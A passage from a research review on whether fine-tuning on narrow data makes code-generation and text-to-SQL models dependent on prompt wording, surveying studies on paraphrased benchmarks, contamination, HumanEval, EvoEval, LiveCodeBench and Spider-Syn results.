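| DPO | 46.5 | 49.1 | 35.4 | 48.2 | 0.022 |
| Problem translation | 44.7 | 46.5 | 38.9 | 43.8 | 0.016 |

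DPO and problem translation brought the score close to zero, but both made the model much less accurate on the original tasks. DPO lowered accuracy by 15 points on those tasks and by 14 on the reworded ones, while raising it by 4 points on the semantic rewrites. Problem translation lowered accuracy by 17 points on the original tasks and did not improve it on any other set. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the second model sometimes misled the first by describing differences that did not exist or getting the problem wrong.

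The score makes these methods look better than they are. Because it is calculated from differences, it falls whenever a model gets worse at the original tasks. The comparison is also with the untuned model, which had little memorisation to remove, so it does not show how to repair a model that has already been through 60 passes.

The two SFT results are odd. Training on the semantic rewrites did not change accuracy on those rewrites but raised accuracy on the original tasks by 7 points, perhaps because Zhang and colleagues chose an early checkpoint, before overfitting set in. The similarity values for the half-and-half run, 0.499 and 0.234, are identical to those of the ordinary run after 20 passes. This may be a coincidence or a copying error. If it is a copying error, the score of 0.354 is meaningless.

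### The same tasks in a new story

GPT-4o's paraphrases stay close to the original sentences. *DyCodeEval* (Chen, Pusarla and Ray, 2025) changes the tasks much more by giving each one a new setting. It uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet in four roles. The first proposes scenarios, such as fraud detection at a bank, and the second assigns each function input a meaning in the chosen scenario. The third rewrites the prompt to fit. The fourth compares the new prompt with the original and with the reference solution, and sends it back if either comparison fails.

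One of the original tasks is to write a function that splits a string into words separated by commas or spaces. In the reworded version, the programmer is developing a recommendation system and has to break a user's post into words to find keywords. The same program is correct for both. BLEU-4 measures shared word sequences, and identical texts score 1. The reworded prompts score 0.17 against the HumanEval originals and 0.02 against the MBPP originals. Prompts in which only individual tokens are replaced, as in ReCode, score 0.82 and 0.76 respectively.

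Chen, Pusarla and Ray deliberately fine-tuned three small models on a quarter, half, three quarters or all of a benchmark. The more of the benchmark a model was trained on, the higher it scored on the original prompts, but its scores on the restated prompts did not rise. For two of the models, they also report the chance that at least one of three programs passes. All three programs answer the same prompt when the original wording is tested, but each answers a different restatement when rewording is tested.

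| | Original prompts, before | Original prompts, after | Restated prompts, before | Restated prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22% | 82% | 17% | 13% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35% | 88% | 31% | 24% |

The gap grew from 5 points to 69 for the smaller model and from 4 to 64 for the larger. None of the gain carried over to the restated prompts, whereas nine tenths did in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Both models scored lower on those prompts than they had before fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning seems to have reduced their general skill somewhat as well.

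Faulty restatements cannot explain a gap of that size. Two graduate students checked whether 60 pairs of prompts kept the same algorithm and difficulty. They disagreed at first on three pairs and settled those by discussion. In a manual sample, 95% of Sonnet's restatements were consistent with the original, compared with 83% of those by the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku. Chen, Pusarla and Ray concede that some restatements contained so much extra information that they might confuse a reader, which could account for the 4 or 5 points that the untuned models lost.

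The most obvious explanation for why memorised answers survived paraphrasing but not restatement as a story is that a paraphrase keeps more of the original wording. It keeps the words that identify the task, while a story about user posts and keywords may contain none of the wording the model practised. The model then has to work out what the story is asking for, and it is no better at that than before training. The restatements count as rewordings under the definition used here because they keep the same tests, but they add this extra step. The experiments also differed in training recipe and model size, with Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters against models of 7 and 8 billion in the first experiment. An experimenter could settle the question by taking one memorising model and moving the prompts away from the original wording in steps.

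### Training on the rewordings

In an older experiment, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) did the reverse. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* describes how they trained models on reworded test items and then tested them on the originals. They were studying contamination, the leaking of test items into training data. Developers usually look for it by searching for matching text, and the worry was that this search would miss a reworded test item that could still teach the model the answer.

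A search for shared sequences of ten words or tokens found none of the reworded HumanEval items. After training on them, CodeLlama 7B went from 32.9% to 67.7% on the original HumanEval, and the 13B model went from 36.0% to 81.1%. Training on the exact test items took both models to 100%, so training on the reworded items produced about half of the possible gain for the smaller model and 70% for the larger. On GSM8K's word problems, Llama 2 models got 84% and 93% of the possible gain.

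The shares on HumanEval are probably lower because "rephrasing" there changed the training programs as well as their descriptions. Yang and colleagues asked for new comments, variable names and examples, different loops and, where feasible, a different algorithm. When the training programs were translations into C, the 13B model reached only 48.2%.

This experiment had no held-out tasks, so some of the gain could be ordinary practice at HumanEval-style problems. In the closest later experiment, *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model with public training data, on half of a set of MBPP tasks and tested it on both that half and the held-out half. Training on exact copies raised accuracy by 16.6 points on the trained half and 2.4 points on the held-out half, a pattern typical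 of memorisation. Training on reworded versions of the tasks raised it by 8.7 points on the half they were based on and 7.2 points on the held-out half. Each score had a standard error of about 3.4 points, so those two gains are indistinguishable. The same training also raised the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%.

So in that case the model had mostly learned to write better short Python programs, and little of the gain came from knowing particular answers. Such practice may explain some of the rise from 36% to 81% after training on reworded versions of the same 164 problems, but probably not all of it. This is a reason to treat a gain on reworded tasks as evidence of memorization only when performance on held-out tasks does not improve, as was the case for Zhang and colleagues.

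### Small training sets, many passes and one paraphraser

Few developers would train a model on 226 tasks for 60 passes, and with more data, repeated passes need not reduce accuracy on other tasks. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 coding examples for ten passes, and its accuracy on HumanEval rose from 37.8% to 50.6%. The model still showed signs of heavy memorisation, since it assigned steadily lower probability to HumanEval's reference solutions as training went on. The drop in Zhang and colleagues' validation scores may therefore occur only with tiny training sets.

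Memorised answers seem to survive rewording easily in other fields too. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, fine-tuned ten models on five benchmarks outside programming, for either one pass mixed with other data or three passes on the benchmark alone. They then counted the questions on which this training had changed the result from right to wrong or from wrong to right. On GSM8K, three passes changed 26% of the results on the original questions, 26% when words were replaced with synonyms, and 27% when typos were added. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects, the figures were 15% for the originals and 14% with synonyms, but 4% for new questions that tested different facts from the same material.

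This matches the pattern from the 226 coding tasks, but after three passes instead of 60. The exception was RepliQA, a benchmark about invented people and places, where replacing words with synonyms reduced the figure from 40% to 31%. A model has no other knowledge of those subjects, so perhaps the exact words matter more as a cue.

Memorised answers may not last, though. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that even 12 repetitions of a benchmark question can stop making a significant difference after enough further training on other data. Zhang and colleagues tested their models straight after fine-tuning, before any further training could have this effect.

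Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the model that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned, may also have been trained on the benchmarks beforehand. Chen, Pusarla and Ray ran their restated benchmarks on a range of released models, and this one scored unusually well on the original HumanEval and MBPP prompts relative to the restated ones. They suspect that it had trained on both benchmarks. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one equivalent of every MBPP task in Olmo 3's training data, and the problem persists in newer models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes how a recent base model, MiMo-V2.5-Base, answered one HumanEval problem and then reproduced the next problem in the benchmark. If Qwen had already been trained on several wordings of the MBPP tasks, that could have made GPT-4o's wordings easier for it to recognise.

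The paraphrases are the weakest part of the evidence. GPT-4o wrote only one for each task, and both untuned models scored slightly higher on its versions than on the originals. Romanou and colleagues suggested that machine-written paraphrases may be easier for language models, which would hide part of any loss of accuracy. Task descriptions written by people who had never seen the original sentence would be a harder test for the memorising models.

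## Does fine-tuning make models more dependent on wording for tasks they have not seen?

In those experiments, models were tested on reworded versions of their own training tasks. Developers usually want a fine-tuned code model to solve new tasks, but it may have improved only at requests that resemble its training prompts. The first evidence on this came in 2024 from comparisons of released models, and it concerned instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on instructions paired with answers so that a model responds to a request instead of continuing the text. Instruction-tuning sets are usually far more varied than 226 MBPP tasks, so instruction-tuned models are an imperfect stand-in for narrowly trained ones.

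### Base and tuned models on EvoEval

Xia, Deng and Zhang (2024), in *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?*, tested 51 models on EvoEval, a suite of 828 problems that GPT-4 derived from HumanEval and the researchers checked by hand. Two of its seven sets keep all 164 original tasks but reword the docstrings, making them longer in "Verbose" and shorter in "Concise". The "Subtle" set changes 100 problems slightly, so that each needs a different program. For example, a function that counted vowels now has to count only the lowercase ones.

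The table gives the average change in pass@1 as a share of the score on HumanEval.

| Change to the prompt | Instruction-tuned models | Base models |
|---|---|---|
| Longer docstring | −3.4% | +0.5% |
| Shorter docstring | −4.0% | +2.1% |
| Small change of meaning | −7.6% | A fall of less than 1% |

Xia and colleagues suggest that the tuned models may have overfitted to HumanEval's exact descriptions, perhaps because the problems had leaked into their training data. If the problems did leak, the tasks were not new to the models, and the result would resemble the one that Chen, Pusarla and Ray got by deliberately fine-tuning on HumanEval. It would then be weak evidence about how wording affects a general skill.

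The differences are also small. A fall of 4.0% is about five problems for a tuned model that solves 70% of HumanEval, and a rise of 2.1% is one or two problems for a base model that solves 40%. Almost all the tuned models did worse on the reworded sets, so luck in the individual scores is a less likely explanation. But they all answered the same 164 rewordings, so a few badly reworded problems could have lowered most of their scores.

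The two groups also received different prompts. Base models continued from the function header and docstring, while tuned models received the same material inside an instruction, in the format their developers recommended. The new docstrings also differ from the old ones in more than wording. The longer ones may add hints and explanations of the examples, and the shorter ones may omit examples. A model that uses examples well would lose accuracy without them, even if phrasing did not affect it.

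Base models can also lose accuracy when tasks are reworded. In *Benchmarking and Revisiting Code Generation Assessment*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write ten paraphrases of each HumanEval description and sampled ten programs for each. The score of InCoder, which had no instruction tuning, fell from 7.9% to 6.3%, a loss of about a fifth. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B fell from 68.0% to 60.1%, a loss of about 12%. But DeepSeek-Coder's score rose to 70.1% when synonyms replaced the variable names.

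The drops on the Subtle set, 7.6% against less than 1% for the base models, are the most striking figures in EvoEval and the hardest to interpret. The Subtle rewrites change the meaning of the task, so a model that fails has responded too little to a change in wording rather than too much. The size of the drop also depends on the baseline. Across all 51 models, scores on the Subtle set were 5.0% lower than on the full HumanEval, but 24.0% lower than on the 100 problems from which the set was made, because those 100 were easier than the rest. The figures for the two groups fit the 5.0% average, so they almost certainly use the full HumanEval as their baseline. Measured against the 100 original problems, the base models' scores probably fell by much more than 1%.

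The group averages also mix very different models. The tuned group includes GPT-4 and Claude 3, whose base versions are not public. The results include a base model of the same size for eight of the tuned models, all from the DeepSeek-Coder and Code Llama families. In six of these eight pairs, the tuned model lost a larger share of its HumanEval score on the Subtle set than the base model did. For example, the base DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B rose from 45.1% to 47.0%, while the tuned version fell from 74.4% to 61.0%. For Code Llama 70B, the base model lost more, falling from 60.4% to 49.0%, while the tuned version fell from 66.5% to 65.0%. If the two models in each pair were equally likely to lose more, the tuned model would do so in at least six of eight pairs about 14% of the time. The pairs therefore give some support to the conclusion that Xia and colleagues drew, but do not establish it.

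### Good at HumanEval, worse at contest problems

In *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) compared HumanEval+ with new problems from programming contests. They collected 511 problems published between May 2023 and May 2024 and noted the date of each, so that they could test a model only on problems that appeared after its training. They tested 18 base models and 34 instruction-tuned ones.

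Scores on HumanEval+ and on the easy contest problems had a correlation of 0.72, and the models fell into two clusters. The first, made up of base and commercial models, did about equally well on both. The second, mostly fine-tuned open models, did well on HumanEval+ and much worse on the contest problems. The smallest tuned DeepSeek-Coder, with 1.3 billion parameters, solved 59.8% of HumanEval+ but only 26.3% of the contest problems.

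This looks like the result of narrow training, and Jain and colleagues suggest that the open models' fine-tuning data was less diverse than the commercial developers' data. The commercial models were also fine-tuned, so fine-tuning in itself cannot be the cause of the imbalance. The open models' gains did carry over to new problems, though less than their HumanEval+ scores suggested. Tuning raised DeepSeek-Coder 33B by 7.3 points on LiveCodeBench, to 23.6%, and Llama 3 70B by 8.2 points, to 28.3%.

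The benchmarks differ in many ways besides wording. A contest problem has a longer statement, may require the program to read its input as text, and often calls for a different algorithm from anything in HumanEval. Even the easy contest problems may be harder. Contamination is another possible explanation, because HumanEval had been public since 2021. Contamination can also occur before fine-tuning. The base version of DeepSeek-Coder 33B solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none from September. Jain and colleagues decided to trust its scores only on problems released after September.

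The two clusters are good evidence that HumanEval+ overstated what some tuned models could do, but they don't show why. Restating the easy contest problems as short docstrings, with the same tests, would have shown how much of the imbalance came from how the problems were presented.

### The same tasks as docstrings and as instructions

BigCodeBench removes one of these difficulties because it states each task both as a long docstring and as a short instruction. The short form leaves out details such as parameter definitions and worked examples, so a lower score on it does not by itself show that a model depends on wording. Changes in the two scores during one model's fine-tuning are more informative.

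Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured this for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B in *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*. They followed a public training recipe that uses two sets of instruction-answer pairs. The first set has 75,000 pairs, for which a language model wrote instructions to fit real open-source code. The second has 110,000 pairs, made by rewriting simple instructions into more complex ones. They trained twelve models on increasing amounts of this data and tested each one. The table gives pass@1 for some of them.

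| Fine-tuning data | Long docstring | Short instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | Not tested |
| 5% of the first set | 38.0% | 36.1% |
| All of the first set | 38.2% | 35.1% |
| First set and 20% of the second | 31.9% | 34.3% |
| Both sets | 27.9% | 33.3% |

After a little training, the model did slightly better with the long docstring, as one would expect, since it contains more information than the short instruction. By the end of training, it did 5 points better with the short instruction. The tasks and tests were the same, so the extra training seems to have made the model worse at using the docstring format in particular. Switching between the two formats is an interface change rather than a rewording, but the narrow-training hypothesis predicts this kind of dependence on presentation.

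Instruction tuning does not always cause this loss. Qwen's developers released their own tuned version of the same model, which scored 46.5% with the long docstrings. It solved 175 tasks that the base model had failed, but failed 97 that the base model had solved. In Chang and colleagues' own run, accuracy rose from 35.9% to 59.3% on another benchmark, where the model had to complete a missing method inside a class from a description in the code. The fall on BigCodeBench therefore depended on both the training data and the test. It also comes from a single run, in which scores on several benchmarks went up and down from one model to the next.

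Asking a model to fill a gap in an existing program is a more drastic change of interface. DeepSeek-Coder 33B solved 64.3% of such problems in the SAFIM benchmark before instruction tuning and 11.0% after it. Much of this drop may come from a failure to stop writing, since a tuned model may produce the right code for the gap but then write a whole function around it. Chang and colleagues read 50 failed answers from the tuned 6.7B model and found unnecessary code in 58% of them, compared with 10% for its base model.

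### Replacing a keyword

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Limited Reasoning Ability on Coding Problems*, Jo, Engelmann and Choi (2025) made much smaller changes to the wording of questions. They gave GPT-4o 1,191 LeetCode questions and kept the 750 it solved. They then had GPT-4o choose up to three keywords in each question, replace them with synonyms and try again. It solved 92.5% of the questions with one synonym, 90.9% with two and 90.7% with three.

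Jo and colleagues conclude that the model relies on familiar sequences of words and does little reasoning. Their selection of questions weakens this conclusion. They started from questions that GPT-4o had just solved, so its score could only go down, and they do not report its score on a second attempt at the unchanged questions. A model that solves such questions 95% of the time would fail about 37 of the 750 on a second attempt, even with no synonyms. The pattern of losses also fits this kind of random variation. The score fell by 56 questions with the first synonym and by only 14 more with the next two, whereas a model that needed the exact words should have lost more with each replacement.

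Some of the synonyms were also poor. In a question about the "number of ways" people can wear different hats, GPT-4o replaced "ways" with "methods", which sounds odd there and has another meaning in programming.

If models depend on how often a word appeared in their training data, rare synonyms should lower accuracy more than common ones. Accuracy was 92% when the synonym was rarer than the original word and 95% when it was more common. With about 340 questions in each group, a difference at least that large would occur by chance roughly one time in nine, and Jo and colleagues call the effect minimal.

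GPT-4o also did better on older questions than on newer ones at the medium and hard levels, which suggests that it had seen some of the older questions in training. The experiment is therefore not a pure test of unseen tasks. It can't show the effect of fine-tuning either, because there was no base version of GPT-4o to compare.

### Prompts that repeat information

Most of the evidence so far comes from HumanEval, where the prompts are short. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) compared HumanEval with 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench, whose prompts are much richer. They tested ten models, from CodeLlama-7B to GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, on prompts that GPT-5-mini had altered in three ways. The table gives the average change in pass@1, in percentage points.

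| Change to the prompt | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Vaguer words and new names | −7.1 | −0.2 |
| One requirement deleted | −11.8 | −0.9 |
| Typos and formatting errors | about −1 | −0.4 |

With the original wording, the models solved an average of 24% of LiveCodeBench problems and 73% of HumanEval problems. Relative to those scores, the vaguer words still reduced accuracy more on HumanEval (about 10%) than on LiveCodeBench (less than 1%).

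Akli and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy. A LiveCodeBench prompt has a full description, a list of constraints, a specification of the input and output, and several worked examples, and these parts overlap. If "sort" becomes "arrange" in the description, an example may still show that the numbers must be in ascending order. In a short docstring, the same edit can remove the only statement of what the program should do.

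This explanation is plausible, but the two benchmarks differ in other ways. HumanEval's problems are older, easier and more likely to be in the training data, so models may recognise the original wording and lose that advantage when it changes. Removing the overlapping parts from LiveCodeBench's prompts, or adding similar ones to HumanEval's, would test the explanation.

The net effect on LiveCodeBench was small, but many individual results changed. With vaguer words and new names, the average model failed 43 problems that it had previously solved and solved 41 that it had previously failed. On HumanEval, it failed 19.5 that it had solved and solved 7.9 that it had failed. On both benchmarks, the models lost about one in six of the problems they had originally solved, so LiveCodeBench's richer prompts did not make these losses any less likely. The net effect was smaller on LiveCodeBench because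 new successes nearly offset the losses.

Akli and colleagues think some of the successes came from removing misleading words. In one problem about exchanging currencies between countries, a model worked through the countries backwards and got the wrong answer. When the prompt used "resources" and "entities" instead, it worked forwards and got the right one. They suggest that the model associated "currency" with an unsuitable solution. They also cite as evidence 69 problems that at least two models solved only after such changes. But there were 411 new successes, and if these had been spread at random among the 1,055 problems, roughly 60 problems would have had two or more. The agreement between models is therefore weak evidence for a shared cause, and Akli and colleagues say their explanations need controlled experiments.

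Part of the loss on HumanEval came from changes to the function names. In a separate run, Akli and colleagues reworded the docstrings but kept the names, and scores fell by 3.9 points on average. Changing the names as well lowered them by another 3.2. Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly higher when only the docstrings were reworded, but lost 7.3 points when the names changed too.

None of this shows whether tuned models are more sensitive to wording than base models, because the comparison does not pair tuned models with base models. It does limit how far EvoEval's results apply to longer prompts. A small gap on HumanEval's short docstrings may disappear when a request includes constraints and examples.

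### One base model, with and without the training

Some of the released tuned models had HumanEval scores that overstated their general ability, and some fine-tuning recipes made a model worse at particular prompt formats. These results don't establish that fine-tuning makes a model's skill depend on wording. That would require the before-and-after comparison described earlier, which tests one base model, with and without the narrow training, on held-out tasks in the training style and in other wordings.

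The tuned and untuned copies would need the same prompt format, which is difficult because base models often don't respond properly to an instruction alone. Jain and colleagues therefore showed the base models a solved example that they did not give the tuned models. Giving both copies the same example would be better for comparing wordings.

A third copy of the model, trained on the same tasks and answers but with prompts written in many styles, would help explain any loss. If only the copy trained on one style lost accuracy on reworded held-out tasks, the uniform prompts would be the cause. If both trained copies lost the same amount, the cause would more likely be the narrow range of tasks or the fine-tuning itself.

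Chang and colleagues used a single base model, but they did not reword the tasks or test the untuned model on the short instructions. Liu and colleagues compared base models with copies fine-tuned on unaltered data. When the prompts changed, the tuned copies lost a smaller share of their accuracy than the base models did, the opposite of the pattern in EvoEval.

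## What has text-to-SQL shown about fine-tuned models and reworded questions?

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question about a database into a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data from tables. The model receives the question and the database's schema, a list of its tables and their columns. According to *Auto prompt sql* (2025), the dominant method before large language models was to fine-tune an encoder-decoder network, in which one part reads the input and another writes the output. For years researchers trained most such models on a single dataset, Spider, and tested them on held-out questions from it. Others then reworded those questions, so text-to-SQL has the longest record of how narrowly trained models perform on reworded tasks that were not in their training data.

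The Spider dataset has 10,181 questions about 200 databases (Qin, Hui and colleagues, 2022, *A Survey on Text-to-SQL Parsing*). Models train on 7,000 of them, and most of the results below come from a development set of 1,034 questions about other databases. Exact match scores a model's query by comparing it with the reference query clause by clause. Execution accuracy runs both queries and compares the results. Test-suite accuracy does the same on several versions of the database, to catch queries that return the right result by luck.

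### Matching words to columns

To write a query, a model has to work out which tables and columns the question refers to, a step called schema linking. One Spider question is "List the name of teachers whose hometown is not Little Lever Urban District." The database has a table of teachers with columns for name and hometown, and the query is:

```sql
SELECT name FROM teacher
WHERE hometown != 'Little Lever Urban District'
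```

The names of the table and both columns appear in the question almost letter for letter, so a model can find them by matching words. *Dr.Spider* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) rewords the question as "Find the name of teachers who were not born in Little Lever Urban District." The correct query is the same, but nothing in the question now matches `hometown`, so the model has to infer that this column records where a teacher was born.

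Most Spider questions repeat the schema's words, probably because the people who wrote them knew SQL and could see the schema. Many early models also had a component that looked for exact matches between the question and the schema. These models therefore depended on matching words partly because of their design, so they are weaker evidence about the effects of fine-tuning.

### Spider-Syn

Gan, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness of Text-to-SQL Models against Synonym Substitution*, removed many of those matches. Four graduate students in computer science replaced words that referred to tables, columns or stored values with common synonyms, such as "telephone" for "phone" and "clients" for "customers". They left "id", "age", "name" and "year" alone because those are the standard words for what they mean. The students reviewed one another's substitutions, and native English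 speakers then checked them. The resulting dataset, Spider-Syn, changes about one word or phrase per question and leaves 161 of the 1,034 development questions unchanged.

The table shows exact-match accuracy for four models trained only on Spider. BERT is a language model pretrained on ordinary text.

| Model | Spider | Spider-Syn | Rewording gap | Relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNN | 48.5% | 23.6% | 24.9 points | 51% |
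| IRNet | 53.2% | 28.4% | 24.8 points | 47% |
| RAT-SQL | 62.7% | 33.6% | 29.1 points | 46% |
| RAT-SQL with BERT | 69.7% | 48.2% | 21.5 points | 31% |

These losses are large for one changed word per question, and the averages slightly understate them because they include questions that didn't change. On the 873 that did, the best model lost about 25 points. Its errors were mostly in the choice of tables and columns, not in the kind of query. On a scale from 0 to 1, its score for the SELECT clause, which names the columns to return, fell from 0.91 to 0.70, while its score for SQL keywords fell only from 0.90 to 0.88.

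Gan and colleagues tried two kinds of remedy on this model. The first, which needs no further training, gives each table and column several alternative names. If one of these names appears in the question, it replaces the original name in the schema that the model receives, so the question and schema use the same word. The second is adversarial training, which adds questions with automatically chosen synonyms to the training set. Gan and colleagues also trained the model on Spider-Syn's own training questions.

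| Treatment of RAT-SQL with BERT | Spider | Spider-Syn | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 48.2% | |
| Alternative names from Spider-Syn | 67.4% | 62.6% | 67% |
| Alternative names chosen automatically | 68.7% | 56.0% | 36% |
| Adversarial training, synonyms chosen in context | 68.7% | 58.5% | 48% |
| Adversarial training, synonyms chosen word by word | 48.7% | 27.7% | None |
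| Training on Spider-Syn | 67.8% | 59.9% | 54% |

The quality of the synonyms matters a lot in adversarial training. The version that failed chose synonyms without considering the rest of the sentence. For example, it replaced "courses" with "trajectory" in a question about which courses are taught on certain days.

The best result is an ideal case, because the alternative names were the same synonyms that the test used. On questions with other synonyms, generated with BERT, the same names lowered accuracy from 48.8% to 44.5%. Training on Spider-Syn had a similar but smaller advantage, since about a third of the substitutions in the development set also occurred in the training set. The result with alternative names still helps explain the original loss. With the same model and questions, changing only the names in the schema recovered two thirds of the lost accuracy. For most of the questions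 that rewording had made it fail, the model could write the query once it could match a word to its column.

### Spider-DK and Dr.Spider

Later test sets changed more than single words. Spider-DK, described by Qin and colleagues, has 535 questions, and 265 of them now require some subject knowledge that the original versions did not. A model may fail these because it lacks that knowledge, so a drop in accuracy on Spider-DK isn't purely an effect of wording.

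Dr.Spider covers 17 kinds of change in about 15,000 pairs of examples. Three change the database, for instance by renaming columns; nine reword the question; and five slightly change the question's meaning. The table gives two models' execution accuracy before and after each group of changes. PICARD is a 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on Spider, while Codex received only a prompt.

| Change | PICARD (fine-tuned) | Codex (prompted) |
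|---|---|---|
| Database | 78.9% → 55.0% | 72.6% → 60.7% |
| Wording of the question | 76.0% → 65.0% | 75.3% → 60.8% |
| Meaning of the question | 76.3% → 74.0% | 74.6% → 73.1% |

PICARD lost much more accuracy when questions were reworded than when "3 youngest winners" was changed to "8 youngest winners", for example. Zhang and colleagues found the reverse with memorised Python tasks. The results probably differ because PICARD's test questions were not in its training data, so it had no memorised answers to repeat.

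PICARD's accuracy fell only from 79.6% to 78.3% when the reworded question kept the words that pointed to columns, values and SQL operations. It fell from 86.9% to 64.9% when the new question only implied a column, for example by asking "which teachers" instead of asking for "the name of teachers".

When questions were reworded, the fine-tuned model, PICARD, still solved 82% of those it had solved in their original form, compared with 77% for Codex. Codex did better when the database changed, and Chang and colleagues suggest this was because it had seen many abbreviated column names in code from GitHub.

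### Ambiguous synonyms

One objection to these tests is that a synonym can make a question ambiguous. If a database records both nationality and country of birth, "country" could mean either. Gan and colleagues avoided that substitution in such databases, and they replaced "flight number" with "flight code" only in the aviation domain. However, they required the reference query to stay the same, but not the exact meaning of the question. One question about "dog pets" became a question about "puppy pets", although the reference query still counts all dogs. A model that scored full marks would therefore give the wrong answer to someone who wanted to know about puppies. But only 27 questions in the whole dataset change a stored value like this, so they can't explain a loss of over 20 points.

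Paraphrasing a whole question is more likely to change its meaning. Chang and colleagues asked crowdworkers for 500 paraphrases of Spider questions, giving them a short description of each database but not its schema. Experts judged that only 270 kept the original meaning. Dr.Spider leaves out those that didn't, and people with SQL expertise reviewed the machine-written paraphrases it uses. Real users often don't know the schema either, so some of their questions will be ambiguous in the same way. A model should perhaps ask what they mean instead of guessing.

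### Fine-tuned and prompted models since 2024

Large language models can write SQL without fine-tuning, so researchers can compare prompted models with fine-tuned ones. Spider's development set has 469 SQL queries that each match several differently worded questions. *The Dawn of Natural Language to SQL* (2024) reports that fine-tuned large models were generally more consistent across those wordings than prompted ones. This is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning generally makes models worse at handling reworded questions, but all of the wordings came from Spider, so they resembled the questions in the fine-tuning data.

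*OmniSQL* (2025) gives a better comparison because it includes test-suite accuracy on both Spider and Spider-Syn for the same model before and after fine-tuning. The OmniSQL models are versions of Qwen2.5-Coder trained on 2.5 million synthetic examples, with questions in nine styles, and on Spider and a newer dataset called BIRD.

| Model | Spider | Spider-Syn | Rewording gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 70.9% | 59.6% | 11.3 points |
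| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, prompted | 73.4% | 63.1% | 10.3 points |
| The same, fine-tuned on Spider and BIRD | 76.9% | 65.9% | 11.0 points |
| OmniSQL-7B | 81.2% | 69.7% | 11.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, prompted | 77.7% | 69.9% | 7.8 points |
| OmniSQL-32B | 80.9% | 69.7% | 11.2 points |

Fine-tuning the 7B model on Spider and BIRD widened the accuracy gap between the original wording and the synonyms by 0.7 points, or about seven questions. The relative drop in accuracy hardly changed, from 14.0% to 14.3%. Accuracy on the synonyms rose four fifths as much as accuracy on the original wording.

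The 32B model looks more like a case of a skill tied to its wording, since it gained 3.2 points on Spider and nothing on Spider-Syn, but its other results make this less convincing. When it answered each question eight times and took a majority vote, fine-tuning widened the gap between the two sets by only 1.4 points. On Spider-Realistic, another set that removes explicit column names, the fine-tuned model scored 5.7 points higher than the prompted one. The scores from before fine-tuning may not be a reliable baseline either, because *OmniSQL* suggests that some open models, including this one, had probably already trained on Spider.

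The loss on Spider-Syn has clearly shrunk since 2021, from between 21 and 29 points to roughly 8 to 12, though the exact improvement is uncertain because the metric changed. Better pretraining is a more likely cause than better fine-tuning, since prompted and fine-tuned models now lose similar amounts. Dr.Spider's results fit this explanation. Chang and colleagues tested three sizes of the pretrained model T5 after fine-tuning on Spider, and the larger ones kept more of their correct answers when questions changed.

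Prompted models can still lose a lot of accuracy when the whole question is reworded. Safarzadeh, Oroojlooyjadid and Roth (2025), in *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL*, had models write new questions from Spider's reference queries and then answer them. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 77.1% to 66.9%, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 62.9% to 42.5%. Each model answered its own paraphrases, so the smaller one may have dropped further because it wrote worse questions. Some paraphrases also lost information. One original question asked for each continent's id, name and number of countries, but its paraphrase asked only for "the distribution of countries across different continents". A sensible answer to the paraphrase could easily leave out the id and be marked wrong.

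*SPENCE* (Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, used GPT-5 to write ten paraphrases of each question and ranked them by how far their grammar differed from the original. All six prompted models lost more than 10 points on the most distant paraphrases of Spider. Reviewers judged that over 85% of a sample of paraphrases kept the original meaning, so faulty paraphrases could account for much of a 10-point loss. But they are unlikely to explain why the losses grew with distance, because the reviewers found no systematic difference in quality between close and distant paraphrases.

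On BIRD, released in 2023, five years after Spider, the same models lost almost no accuracy on paraphrased questions. Safarzadeh and colleagues see this as a sign that Spider's questions were in the models' training data. That would explain why even models not deliberately fine-tuned on Spider depend on its wording. But the two datasets also differ in style and difficulty, and paraphrasing may have made some BIRD questions easier. For example, one paraphrase replaced "Elementary School District" with "DOC 52", the code required in the query.

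*RingSQL* (2026) suggests that the choice of training data still matters. It describes training a model on synthetic questions that a language model had rephrased. When the rephrasing model was given no examples of the benchmarks' style, the trained model scored slightly higher on Spider-Syn and Spider-Realistic but lower on Spider itself. The effect is small, but we would expect it if training on Spider-like questions partly teaches a model Spider's phrasing.

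*SQLoom* (2026) reports a much smaller loss. Its method trains a model on properties of SQL itself, such as syntax and logic, and raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's score on Spider from 62.9% to 88.7%. The tuned model lost at most 0.6 points on Spider-Syn, Spider-DK and Spider-Realistic, while agent-based systems lost 8.9 points on Spider-Syn. Unless its training included Spider-Syn's synonyms, this result also answers most of the objection that the reworded questions are ambiguous, because a model could not score that well if many of them were unclear.

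## Do current coding agents depend on how a request is worded?

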